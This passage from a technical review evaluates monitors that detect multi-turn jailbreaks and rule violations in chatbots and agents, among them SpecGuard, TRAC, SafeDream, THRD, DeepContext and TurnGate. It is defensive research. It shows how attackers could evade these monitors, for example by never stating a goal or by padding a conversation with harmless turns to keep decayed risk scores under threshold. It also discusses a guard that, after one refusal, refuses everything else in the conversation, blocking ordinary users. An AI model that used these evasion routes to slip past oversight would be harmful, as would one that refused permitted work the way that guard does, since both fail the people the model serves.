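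The conversations are also short, averaging just under five turns. SpecGuard did slightly better on those with five or more turns than on those with three or four. That is reassuring, but it doesn't test whether SpecGuard would catch a plan that someone mentions in turn 2 and returns to in turn 40.

### What the benchmark labels mean

SafeMTData counts an ActorAttack conversation as positive even if the model refuses at the end. This is an odd fit for SpecGuard's rules, which all require a reply with real content and no effective refusal.

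The origin of the data makes it odder. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), the paper behind the dataset, used a judge model to find where the attacked model first gave a harmful answer in each conversation, then inserted a refusal there. It built 1,680 safety dialogues this way, the same as the number of positives in SpecGuard's test, so these are probably the same conversations.

If so, and if the judge found the right point, the positives contain no harmful answer. A monitor that detected only harmful help should flag none of them, but SpecGuard flagged 90.7%. It presumably reacted to earlier replies that the judge had labelled harmless, or failed to recognise some refusals. The result suggests that SpecGuard can recognise an attack in progress, but provides little evidence on whether its alarms coincide with harm. In runtime mode, SpecGuard would block replies that the dataset's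 own judge let through.

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,053 conversations in the two languages together, while Li and colleagues report 7,241 and don't explain the difference. In the original benchmark, human annotators played the user and tried one of seven jailbreak methods on a chatbot. Language models then scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a conversation's lowest score became its final score. A score below 7 counted as a successful attack.

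Cao and colleagues don't describe a set of harmless conversations, so the negatives in SpecGuard's test may be jailbreak attempts that failed. Telling failed attempts from successful ones is a sensible test, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor disturbs ordinary users.

SpecGuard's verdicts match the labels in about 98% of the Chinese conversations and 93% of the English ones. In a check of 100 conversations, human experts agreed with the automatic judge somewhat more than 80% of the time. If the labels come from the judge's scores, SpecGuard agrees with the judge more often than the experts did, which is another reason for caution, although the two kinds of agreement aren't strictly comparable.

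SafeMTData's negatives are also hard to trace. SpecGuard's test has 2,834 conversations, but Hugging Face's *SafeMTData* page lists only about 2,280 rows, so at least 550 of the conversations must come from somewhere else.

The choice of harmless test conversations can greatly change the results. In SpecGuard's test, WildGuard had a false-positive rate of about 1% on both versions of SafeDialBench. In the *SafeDream* paper, its rate on SafeDialBench was 17.7%, because the researchers had built harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. Li and colleagues quote SafeDream's F1 scores of about 0.90 for context but warn that the protocols differ. SpecGuard might well raise more false alarms too if its harmless conversations were as hard to classify as SafeDream's.

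### One attack in a thousand conversations

More than half of the conversations in the English benchmark are positive. In ordinary traffic, attacks are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that SpecGuard performs as it did on the English set. Out of a million conversations,

- 1,000 are attacks, and the monitor catches 969 of them
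- 999,000 are harmless, and the monitor flags 106,893 of them

The precision is 969 ÷ (969 + 106,893), or about 0.9%, compared with about 92% on the benchmark. A reviewer would read about 111 flagged conversations to find one attack, and an operator who blocked every flagged reply would interrupt more than a tenth of harmless conversations. With the recall and false-positive rate from the Chinese set, precision would rise to 3.4%.

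The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. At that rate, there would be fewer than two false alarms among the 1,634 negatives in the English set, which is too small to establish such a rate.

The false-positive rate in ordinary traffic could be lower than 10.7%, because most people ask about recipes, homework or code, and their conversations contain few of the terms in SpecGuard's dictionaries. It could also be higher, as happened when Sheta and colleagues moved from synthetic conversations to real ones. Li and colleagues included real WildChat conversations in their development data but don't report a false-positive rate for them.

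At rates close to these, an alarm alone shouldn't block a reply. It could send the draft to a slower, more accurate check, which would have to examine about one conversation in nine.

### Whether a fixed set of rules must have gaps

A more general objection applies to any fixed set of rules. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May, after the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

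Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, about the length of computer programs. Let x be a prompt that the policy forbids, let n be a large number, and consider the statement

"every program that outputs x is longer than n"

There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many x.

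Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A program could then search all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is shorter than n bits but still outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't prove any statement of this kind once n is large enough.

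The proof shows that a checker can't verify certain truths about forbidden prompts, but these truths concern the length of programs. They don't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In the proof, he takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A filter that blocks every message is a counterexample to his conclusion, because the proof applies to it but no attack gets past it.

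Such a filter is useless, and a better theorem might show that every *useful* guardrail has gaps, but Vassilev's theorem doesn't require the guardrail to be useful. His version for real systems, which limit prompt length, relies on the same kind of statement. That limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, though nobody could write it.

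Vassilev also gives a practical warning that doesn't depend on the proof. People can express the same intention through metaphor, fiction, professional language or a gradual change of subject, and a finite set of rules is unlikely to anticipate them all. SpecGuard's gaps are easy to find by reading its rules. Eight of the ten depend on *harmful objective*, *harm context* or *objective source*, and the other two need an earlier refusal or partial help. No rule matches if a user never states a purpose, avoids the terms that would activate *harm context* and receives full answers from the start.

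NIST recommends that developers use red teams to look for new attacks, update their guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. These measures are meant to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

Auditable rules are easy to update. When an investigator finds an attack that SpecGuard missed, the trace shows whether a matcher missed a fact or whether the matchers found all the facts but no rule combined them. If no rule combined them, she can write an eleventh. The monitor raises an alarm when any rule matches, so the new rule can't cancel an existing alarm. She can then replay old conversations and count how many harmless ones the new rule would flag. A developer who retrains a neural guard can run the same test, but he can't know in advance that the guard will still catch the attacks it caught before.

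Changing a matcher is riskier because all ten rules require a final reply that isn't an effective refusal. A new refusal phrase that is too broad could stop any of them from firing. For example, the phrase might match a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the steps.

Li and colleagues don't test how SpecGuard performs as attackers adapt to its rules and defenders revise them. Their threat model includes an adaptive attacker who chooses each message based on the replies, but the experiments replay finished conversations whose attackers never faced SpecGuard. Neither the main text nor the appendices describe an attacker who knows the rules or learns from blocked drafts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them, but argue that defenders benefit more because they can revise the rules. That advantage depends on how soon defenders learn of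 a successful evasion, but SpecGuard produces a witness only for the attacks it catches.

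## Auditing, predicting and intervening with linear temporal logic

SpecGuard can withhold a reply only after the chatbot has drafted it. Alamdari and colleagues also try to predict violations a few steps ahead and change what the model does next, using a framework called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). Like SpecGuard, TRAC labels events, then checks LTL rules over the labels, without access to the model's internals. The test rules come from delivery planning, cooking and laboratory tasks, so the experiments concern agents that break instructions without an attacker's involvement.

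### Rewriting a rule after every step

SpecGuard compiles each rule into an automaton. TRAC keeps the rule as a formula and rewrites it after every step, a technique called progression. The new formula, the residual, describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The main cases are:

- p becomes *true* if the labeller reports p at this step, and *false* otherwise
- X φ becomes φ
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten for this step) ∨ F φ
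- G φ becomes (φ rewritten for this step) ∧ G φ

The paper's formula F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) requires an agent to pick something up and put it down at some later step. In the example, the agent looks around, picks up a cup, walks to a table and puts the cup down.

| Step | Propositions | Residual after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) |
| 1 | ∅ | F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) |
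| 2 | {pickup} | F putdown |
| 3 | ∅ | F putdown |
| 4 | {putdown} | *true* |

In step 2, the case for F gives F putdown ∨ F(pickup ∧ X F putdown). The right-hand part also requires a later putdown, so the formula simplifies to F putdown. TRAC reports a rule as satisfied when its residual becomes *true*, violated when it becomes *false*, and undecided until then.

The residual serves the same purpose as an automaton's state but is human-readable. An operator can also add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything.

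Progression sometimes leaves a rule undecided when its verdict is already certain. For example, no trace can satisfy F p ∧ G ¬p, but the residual doesn't change while p stays false, so TRAC keeps reporting the rule as undecided. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier argument that such formulas are rare in real specifications.

A variant, TRAC_R, restarts each rule from its original formula after a verdict. This lets it count repeated violations and continue monitoring after a labelling error, but it also deletes the rule's history. For example, the rule ¬box U measure (U means "until") forbids the agent from boxing a substance until it has measured its temperature. The measurement satisfies the rule, so TRAC_R restarts it. If the agent boxes the substance in the next step, TRAC_R reports a violation, although the agent acted in the right order. To avoid this, the labeller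 would have to keep a proposition such as "has measured" true.

### Formal checking against language-model judges

Like SpecGuard, TRAC can check a system online, while it acts, or audit a stored log offline. The auditor runs the same monitor on successively longer prefixes of the log. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) likewise uses a single rule language to measure and enforce tool-using agents' compliance with procedures.

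Alamdari and colleagues compared methods for auditing logs that several language-model agents produced in three simulated environments. The last column gives the range of labelling accuracy across six models.

| Environment | Task | Rules | Example of a rule | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | After taking an item, examine it in the next step | 87–99% |
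| ScienceWorld | Use a thermometer | 5 | After opening a door, go through it in the next step | 98–99% |

The models ranged from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, each model read a whole log with the rules in English and marked the actions that broke them. Some judges also received examples, either alone or with the correct propositions for every step. As a labeller, each model only supplied propositions to TRAC_R.

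Across 40 runs, TRAC_R with a language-model labeller achieved the highest F1 scores, though the paper only plots them and doesn't give the values. Small labelling models combined with formal checking matched or outperformed the largest models used as judges. This could make auditing cheaper, although a labeller has to be queried about every action, while a judge processes the log only once.

The comparison favours TRAC_R because TRAC_R itself, running on perfect labels, produced the correct answers. It could therefore lose points only through errors in its labels. The judges worked from English versions of the rules and lost points wherever their reading differed from the formula. The models are also more than a year old, so the result may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026.

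Labelling accuracy in IPC-Trucks was almost the same for all six models, which suggests that a larger model wouldn't help. This may be because some of the propositions, such as whether an area of the truck is free, depend on earlier actions.

### Why a long order of events is hard to judge

Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty seems to be combining the events rather than recognising them. A labeller answers a narrow question about one action, but a judge with 100 actions and 27 rules has to check 2,700 action-rule combinations in a single answer, and many of them depend on actions far apart in the log. TRAC carries the result of each step forward in the residual, so it never has to search the log again.

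Alamdari and colleagues isolated this difficulty with artificial logs in which each step names an animal, a colour, a shape and a number. The models had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and their answers became nearly random at larger gaps. Frontier models stayed accurate at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell as the gap grew when the formula branched into 16 possible sequences. More rules or more objects per step had similar effects, and adding the LTL formula to the prompt didn't reliably help.

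The logs grew longer as the gap widened, so their length may explain part of the decline. The judges also had no tools. A model that can run code could write its own checker, but code would still do the checking.

This argument against judges is weaker for jailbreaks than for agents with long logs. The conversations in SpecGuard's test average just under five turns, well below the gap at which the smaller models began to fail, though a turn of conversation contains far more text than one of these artificial steps.

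### How one missing label changes the verdict

The door rule from ScienceWorld, R = G(open → X through), requires an agent that opens a door to go through it in the next step.

| Step | Correct labels | Residual | Labels with one omission | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {open} | through ∧ R | {open} | through ∧ R |
| 2 | {through} | R | ∅ | *false* |

Because the labeller missed *through*, TRAC reports a violation that never happened. If the labeller misses *open* instead, the residual stays at R, and TRAC could miss a real violation if the agent turns back.

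If the labeller is 98% accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that 50 labels are all correct is only 36%. At 78% accuracy, it is practically zero. But most errors don't affect the verdict, because a missing *through* matters only in the step after the agent has opened a door. An operator therefore can't judge from average accuracy how reliable the verdicts are. The labeller's error rate in the steps that determine whether a rule was followed would be more useful.

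### Sampling what the model might do next

A predictive monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps. TRAC's version copies the history so far, has the model continue it several times, and runs the checker on each continuation:

estimated risk = continuations with a violation ÷ continuations sampled

Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead but don't report how many continuations they sampled or what level of risk triggered an intervention. Suppose the monitor samples ten continuations and uses a risk threshold of 0.3. An agent is carrying a substance it hasn't measured, and in four of the ten continuations it boxes the substance within three steps without measuring it. The estimated risk is 0.4, so the monitor intervenes while the agent can still measure the substance. An ordinary monitor would raise the alarm only when the agent boxed it.

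Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the true risk were 20%, the monitor would intervene unnecessarily 32% of the time, because at least three of the ten continuations would contain a violation. If the true risk were 40%, it would fail to intervene 17% of the time. With 100 samples, both error rates would fall below 2%.

Sampling more continuations takes more compute. Ten continuations of three steps require 30 extra model calls before each action, or 600 over a task of 20 steps, and the labeller has to process the output of every call. Even if the ten continuations run in parallel, the agent has to wait for three calls in a row before each action.

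The estimate also describes a slightly different agent, because Alamdari and colleagues generated the agent's actions at a temperature of 0.2, which makes the output fairly predictable, but sampled the continuations at 0.8. The higher temperature reveals more of the ways a run could go wrong, but it also means that the share of bad continuations no longer equals the risk that the agent itself will break the rule.

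A language model could also estimate the risk directly. For example, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests that a model trained on driving logs could predict braking when a pedestrian approaches a crossing, which would let a monitor assess the danger sooner.

### Intervening before the violation

Alamdari and colleagues tested three responses to a predicted violation:

- Generate five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
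- Add the residual formula to the prompt in plain English, as a reminder.
- Take the next action from the same model with a different prompt, which tells it to follow the rules and doesn't mention the task.

In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these responses reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. On its own, this is an easy standard to meet, because even if none of the three responses had any effect, at least one would have a lower violation rate than the unmonitored agent by chance in about three out of four combinations. An operator also has to choose a response before knowing which one will work.

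*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses runs of the agent recorded in advance instead of sampling live. It reduces each state to a few propositions and counts how often one state follows another to build a Markov chain. From this chain, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. In the paper's example, an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the required 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The calculation takes 430 milliseconds on average, or less than 50 if the monitor looks up stored results.

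For household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report these results:

| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevents almost all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserve about four-fifths of the completed tasks but leave more unsafe runs. In separate driving simulations, the false-alarm rate on safe runs was zero when the required probability was 0.3, 75% when it was 0.5 and 100% when it was 0.7. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, although a statistical guarantee for the driving tests would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs.

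### Predicting what an attacker will type

Neither Alamdari and colleagues nor Wang, Poskitt and colleagues included adversarial conversations in their experiments. Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on such conversations, but the attackers in those conversations never faced SpecGuard.

The difference matters most for prediction. TRAC leaves all future inputs empty when it samples a continuation, so the continuation contains no further messages from the user. This can work for an agent that follows its own plan. But in the lock conversation, the man says in turn 2 that he plans to look round his neighbour's flat, and continuations sampled at that point would not include his later request for steps. The estimated risk would therefore probably be close to zero.

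A second language model could play the user, but the operator would have to decide what kind of user to imitate. A simulated average user will rarely ask for the steps, so the monitor will underestimate the risk, while a simulated attacker will make the monitor interrupt many harmless conversations. A Markov chain learned from old conversations has the same weakness, because an attacker can behave differently from the users in those conversations.

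Attackers also make labelling errors harder to predict, because they can rephrase a request until the labeller misses it, whereas an agent in a kitchen simulation doesn't choose its words to mislead the labeller.

### From a written policy to a formula

Even with perfect labels, a monitor will make mistakes if its formulas misstate the rules. Alamdari and colleagues translated the TextWorld and ScienceWorld rules by hand. Language models can draft such translations. Cohen and Peled (2024) prompted one to turn English rules into past-time LTL, build a monitor from each formula and check its own output. An operator may have to translate each policy only once, whereas CaMeLoT needs a new translation for every user's prompt.

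Policies written in English are often ambiguous, however. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", which has at least three readings. The table applies these readings to finished conversations with one request and one grant.

| Reading | Formula | Grant in the same turn | Grant one turn later | Grant three turns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
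| In the same step | G(request → grant) | kept | broken | broken |
| In the next step | G(request → X grant) | broken | kept | broken |
| At some later step | G(request → X F grant) | broken | kept | kept |

Suppose the request is a mention of self-harm and the grant is a helpline number. Most people would want the number in the same reply, but two of the three formulas would count that as a violation. Replacing X F with F would allow the number in the same turn or any later one, but a rule without a deadline can't be violated while the chat is open. A policy that allows one turn of delay needs another formula, G(request → (grant ∨ X grant)).

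LTLGuard translates requirements into LTL using small open models that an organisation can run on its own computers. It restricts the output to valid LTL, adds similar translations to the prompt as examples, and checks the resulting formulas for contradictions. On a benchmark of 36 difficult sentences, its formulas matched the experts' reading for 75.0%, or 77.8% if other plausible readings also counted.

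But 15 of the 36 sentences had the same structure as examples in LTLGuard's collection. When Andresel and colleagues removed those examples, the figures fell to 50.0% and 63.9%. These lower figures are a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar policy. In that test, 97.2% of the formulas were still valid LTL, so valid syntax is little evidence that a translation is correct.

Wording affected the result too. The same version of LTLGuard correctly translated "every message is eventually delivered", but turned "no message is left undelivered" into a formula that requires delivery at every step. It got four of six such phrasings right, and both errors involved sentences beginning with "no". The sample is tiny, but the pattern could matter because safety policies contain many prohibitions.

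These tests use single requirements or small sets of them, and don't include conversations or attacks. They measure agreement with a particular human reading of the requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) similarly uses one human-written formula as the reference for each of its 15 requirements.

LTLGuard's consistency check finds rules that no trace can satisfy together, including contradictions that TRAC could leave undecided indefinitely. In one such set, every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. When the wording was slightly different, the model mistranslated the second rule as "there are no requests", and the check exposed the error because the formula contradicted the last rule. The check misses mistranslations that don't create a contradiction. For example, "in the next step"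 is just as consistent as "in the same step", so this kind of check can't determine which is the correct translation of the policy.

Asking the policy's author works better. On the same 36 sentences, the older tool nl2spec, using the model Codex, matched the experts' reading in 44.4% of cases, and in 86.1% after users corrected parts of the translation. Andresel and colleagues also describe LLMon, a 2025 tool that generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user traces on which they disagree. Someone who can't read LTL can still judge these traces, for example by saying whether a helpline number in the same reply comes soon enough.

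## Detectors that learn or score a running state of the conversation

An operator who can't write a policy as a formula may still be able to collect conversations and label the ones that went wrong. Several detectors learn from such examples, or get risk scores from a language model, instead of checking written rules. Many of them update a number or a list of numbers after each turn, which serves the same purpose as an automaton's state.

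*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes Temporal Context Awareness, an early proposal from March 2025, as scoring the whole conversation for risk again at every turn. The method kept no running state of the conversation.

### Adding scores that fade

The simplest running state is a sum in which old scores gradually lose weight:

S(t) = 0.8 × S(t − 1) + r(t), with S(0) = 0

Here r(t) is the risk score of turn t. The old total shrinks by a fifth each turn, so a remark loses half its weight in about three turns. The table uses the earlier invented scores for the man with the absent neighbour and the hobbyist, whose conversations end with the same message.

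| Turn | Man's score | Man's sum | Hobbyist's score | Hobbyist's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the two. Unlike a plain sum, this score also stays below the threshold in long harmless chats. If each turn adds 0.10, the score never rises above 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

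The decay works like a validity window that closes gradually, and an attacker can evade it in the same way. If the man asks seven harmless questions instead of one before requesting the steps, his sum reaches only 0.797 and he gets the steps.

*SafeDream* uses a related method called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which statisticians developed in the 1950s to detect changes in a process. It converts each score to log-odds, subtracts a baseline κ, and never lets the total fall below zero:

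G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + ln(r(t) ÷ (1 − r(t))) − κ)

The baseline κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If κ is −2.5 (a score of about 0.08), the man's total goes from 0.30 to 2.60, 2.16 and 4.86, while the hobbyist's goes from 0.30 to 0, 0 and 2.70. A threshold of 4 separates them. Each harmless question lowers the man's total by 0.44, so if he asked three before the last request instead of one, his total would end just below the threshold, at 3.97.

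The SafeDream paper cites a proof that CUSUM detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The classical result assumes independent observations with known distributions, but an attacker can choose messages to evade the detector. The baseline, κ, can also cause false alarms in long chats. If κ exactly equals the harmless average, the total has no tendency to fall during an ordinary conversation, and random variation will eventually carry it over any threshold. Short test conversations are unlikely to reveal this.

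### SafeDream's imagined futures

SafeDream feeds the conversation, up to the user's latest message, into the language model Qwen2.5-7B and reads the activity of one internal layer. A trained component compresses this activity into 69 numbers, and another turns them into a risk score. A third predicts how the 69 numbers would change after further messages.

SafeDream uses the prediction when G is close to the threshold but still below it. It simulates eight three-turn continuations with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If G ends much higher on average after the attack messages, the detector raises the alarm early.

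This avoids a weakness of TRAC, whose sampled continuations contain no user messages. But the simulated messages come from the training data, so they may not resemble a new kind of attack. The comparison also measures how easily an attacker could exploit the conversation from this point, not whether this user is attacking. With an alarm threshold of 4 and a lower limit of 2, the hobbyist would enter the uncertain zone in turn 4, and a large gap between the two simulations would then set off an alarm.

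On three benchmarks, SafeDream had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.90 and false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Its alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the compliance point, the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers marked as harmful. TARS, a defence that changes the model's weights, reacted 0.31 to 0.55 turns early but had fewer false positives, at 4.2% to 5.9%. On average, the five guard models in the comparison reacted after the harmful reply. All the conversations came from existing datasets, so the attackers were not responding to SafeDream.

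### THRD's three judgements

THRD needs no training. Ma and colleagues prompt a language model for three judgements: how risky the current message is on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the conversation as a whole looks malicious, and whether the model's last reply may have helped an attack. The last two come from the previous turn and combine into a single history term W, which is zero if both are favourable. With R for the current message's score, the formula simplifies to

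F = R + W × (5 − R) ÷ 4

The history therefore raises the total part of the way from the current score to the maximum of 5. If W is 3 for the man with the absent neighbour and 0 for the hobbyist, and their last message scores 2, the man's total is 4.25 and the hobbyist's is 2. THRD answers normally up to 2, adds safety constraints up to 3.5 and refuses above that, so it refuses the man and answers the hobbyist.

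THRD then adds a fixed penalty if the total hasn't fallen over the last three turns. As written, a total that stays the same meets this condition, so even a harmless conversation can receive the penalty.

*Cognitive Firewall* calls this score "time-decayed", but the factor (5 − R) ÷ 4 depends on the current message's risk, not on the age of earlier messages. The component that examines the history rereads the conversation each time, and an old remark counts for as long as that component flags it as suspicious.

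After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. When Ma and colleagues removed this rule, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule does stop attackers who try again. But one mistaken refusal also blocks the rest of an ordinary user's conversation. Ma and colleagues measured excessive caution with XSTest, which can't detect this problem because it is a set of single questions. THRD raised refusals on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama, mainly because the message scorer reacted to individual words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

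THRD is also slow. On a single consumer graphics card, the three judgements take about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, mostly because of the rereading.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the order of turns matters by shuffling the history before the analysis. Shuffling raised the success rate of Tempest attacks from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. All seven versions of the scoring formula they tried kept success below 2%. Both the order and the formula look fairly unimportant in these results, but defences without memory already stop Tempest well, and X-Teaming would have been a harder test.

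Both attack programs adapted to the defended models' replies, but neither exploited knowledge of THRD's scoring. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attack optimised against it could succeed more often.

### A network that learns what to keep

The decay factor of 0.8 is the same for a question about football and a question about the neighbour's door. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent neural network to control how much of the past is kept after each message. Such a network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each item to the next.

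A small language model first converts the user's message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network then updates its hidden state h:

h(t) = (1 − z) × h(t − 1) + z × c

Here c is a candidate for the new state, which the network calculates from the message and part of the old state. The update gate z is between 0 and 1 and also depends on the message and the old state. Each of the 2,048 numbers in a layer's state has its own z. If one of these numbers is 0.8 and its candidate value is 0, a gate of 0.1 reduces it to 0.72, while a gate of 0.9 reduces it to 0.08. In principle, the network could learn to keep a stated goal almost intact through ten questions about football.

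A classifier receives the new state together with the current embedding, so that a blatant request can set off the alarm without any history.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.84. The best baselines, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, reached 0.67. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 when given the last five turns and 0.42 when given the whole conversation. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn.

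These figures imply about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. If one in 1,000 conversations were an attack, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, which is in the same range as SpecGuard.

Several features of the test favour DeepContext. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as its training data, although Albrethsen and colleagues kept the individual samples separate. They work for Highflame, which plans to build its security pipeline on the detector. The test also used recorded attacks, so nobody tried to evade the detector.

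DeepContext is also limited against Crescendo because its encoder reads only the user's messages. If two chatbots receive the same messages, and one replies with generalities while the other gives working instructions, DeepContext gives both conversations the same score.

### When a detector counts turns

The jailbreaks in DeepContext's test had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the harmless conversations. A rule that flagged every conversation of seven or more turns, regardless of content, would catch at least half of the jailbreaks.

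Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show in *PSYCHOPASS* how misleading such a difference can be. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and converted every message into an embedding, so that each conversation became a path through embedding space. They then predicted which attacks had succeeded from the shape of the path, with a near-perfect AUC of 0.991.

The classifier relied most on the number of turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed that input, the AUC stayed at 0.991, because path length gave the same information. If every message lies one unit from the previous one, a three-turn conversation with six messages has a path length of 5, and an eight-turn conversation has a path length of 15. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, so the classifier had mostly learned when the experimenters' program stopped the conversation.

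They then compared only the first six turns of each conversation, which left 2,926 conversations and excluded the attacks that had succeeded sooner. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the attacks predicted to succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in the set. The shape of a conversation therefore seems to help predict whether an attack will succeed, but far less than the first result suggested. All the conversations were attacks, so the experiment doesn't measure how many ordinary users such a detector would flag.

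The confound between conversation length and attacks can also differ in direction from one dataset to another. In PsychoPass, the short conversations were the successful attacks, while in DeepContext's test set, long conversations were more often attacks. A detector that learned one of these patterns would do badly on the other dataset.

DeepContext's recurrent state could easily count turns, but this evidence doesn't prove that it does. Albrethsen and colleagues don't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of content. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths, and comparing the two would show whether DeepContext relies on length. SpecGuard can't learn this shortcut because none of its propositions refers to the number of turns, though a longer conversation still gives its rules more chances to match.

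### The turn that completes the harm

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the right moment to intervene as the closure turn, the first turn at which the information delivered so far, together with the draft reply, would be enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal. A detector that classifies whole conversations doesn't have to find this turn. The paper's monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the draft reply, then passes or blocks the draft.

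The definition of the closure turn covers an attacker who collects a harmful answer in parts that are each harmless, since the closure turn is the one that supplies the last missing part. SafeDream's compliance point may never occur in such a conversation, because it requires a single reply that classifiers mark as harmful.

Shen and colleagues treat the problem as deciding when to stop. Training rewards TurnGate for passing a draft before the closure turn and for blocking at it. It penalizes TurnGate for passing the closure turn, for blocking a harmless conversation and, less heavily, for blocking an attack too soon. In one version of the scoring, a block in turn 3 when closure comes in turn 5 receives 3/5 of the full credit. A stricter version squares the fraction, giving 9/25.

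SafeDream counts an early alarm as a success, whereas TurnGate penalizes it. Stopping a real attacker two turns early does no harm, but a student could have written the same first three messages, so a monitor that blocks them in attacks will probably block some of them in ordinary conversations too. TurnGate's penalty makes sense if operators can't tell these users apart at turn 3.

Shen and colleagues generated examples with a program that asks commercial models harmless-looking questions, searching for ways to reach a harmful goal in chemistry or cybersecurity. After each answer, an evaluator decides whether the information is enough to reach the goal. The dataset has 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical terms. Shen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the correct decision for each turn, then improved it with reinforcement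 learning using the rewards described above.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reads messages and replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reads only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
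| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the share of missed attacks by 20 percentage points. Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better timing, but only 7 of those points came from blocks at the closure turn, while the other 13 came from early blocks. TurnGate also stops about one in six of the harmless conversations, but these are deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday traffic could be much lower.

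The two GPT-5.2 monitors differ in their instructions as well as in whether they are given the replies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. The one without replies misses fewer attacks but blocks far more harmless conversations, so it may just be more prone to block any conversation.

Shen and colleagues also ran the attack program directly against TurnGate. After a block, the program could return to an earlier point and try another route. It reached 26% of its goals with the smallest budget of attempts and just under 68% with five times as many. Five independent rounds with a 26% chance each would produce at least one success 78% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the increase. Against Intention Analysis, the strongest baseline they mention for this test, the program reached about 77% of its goals at the largest budget.

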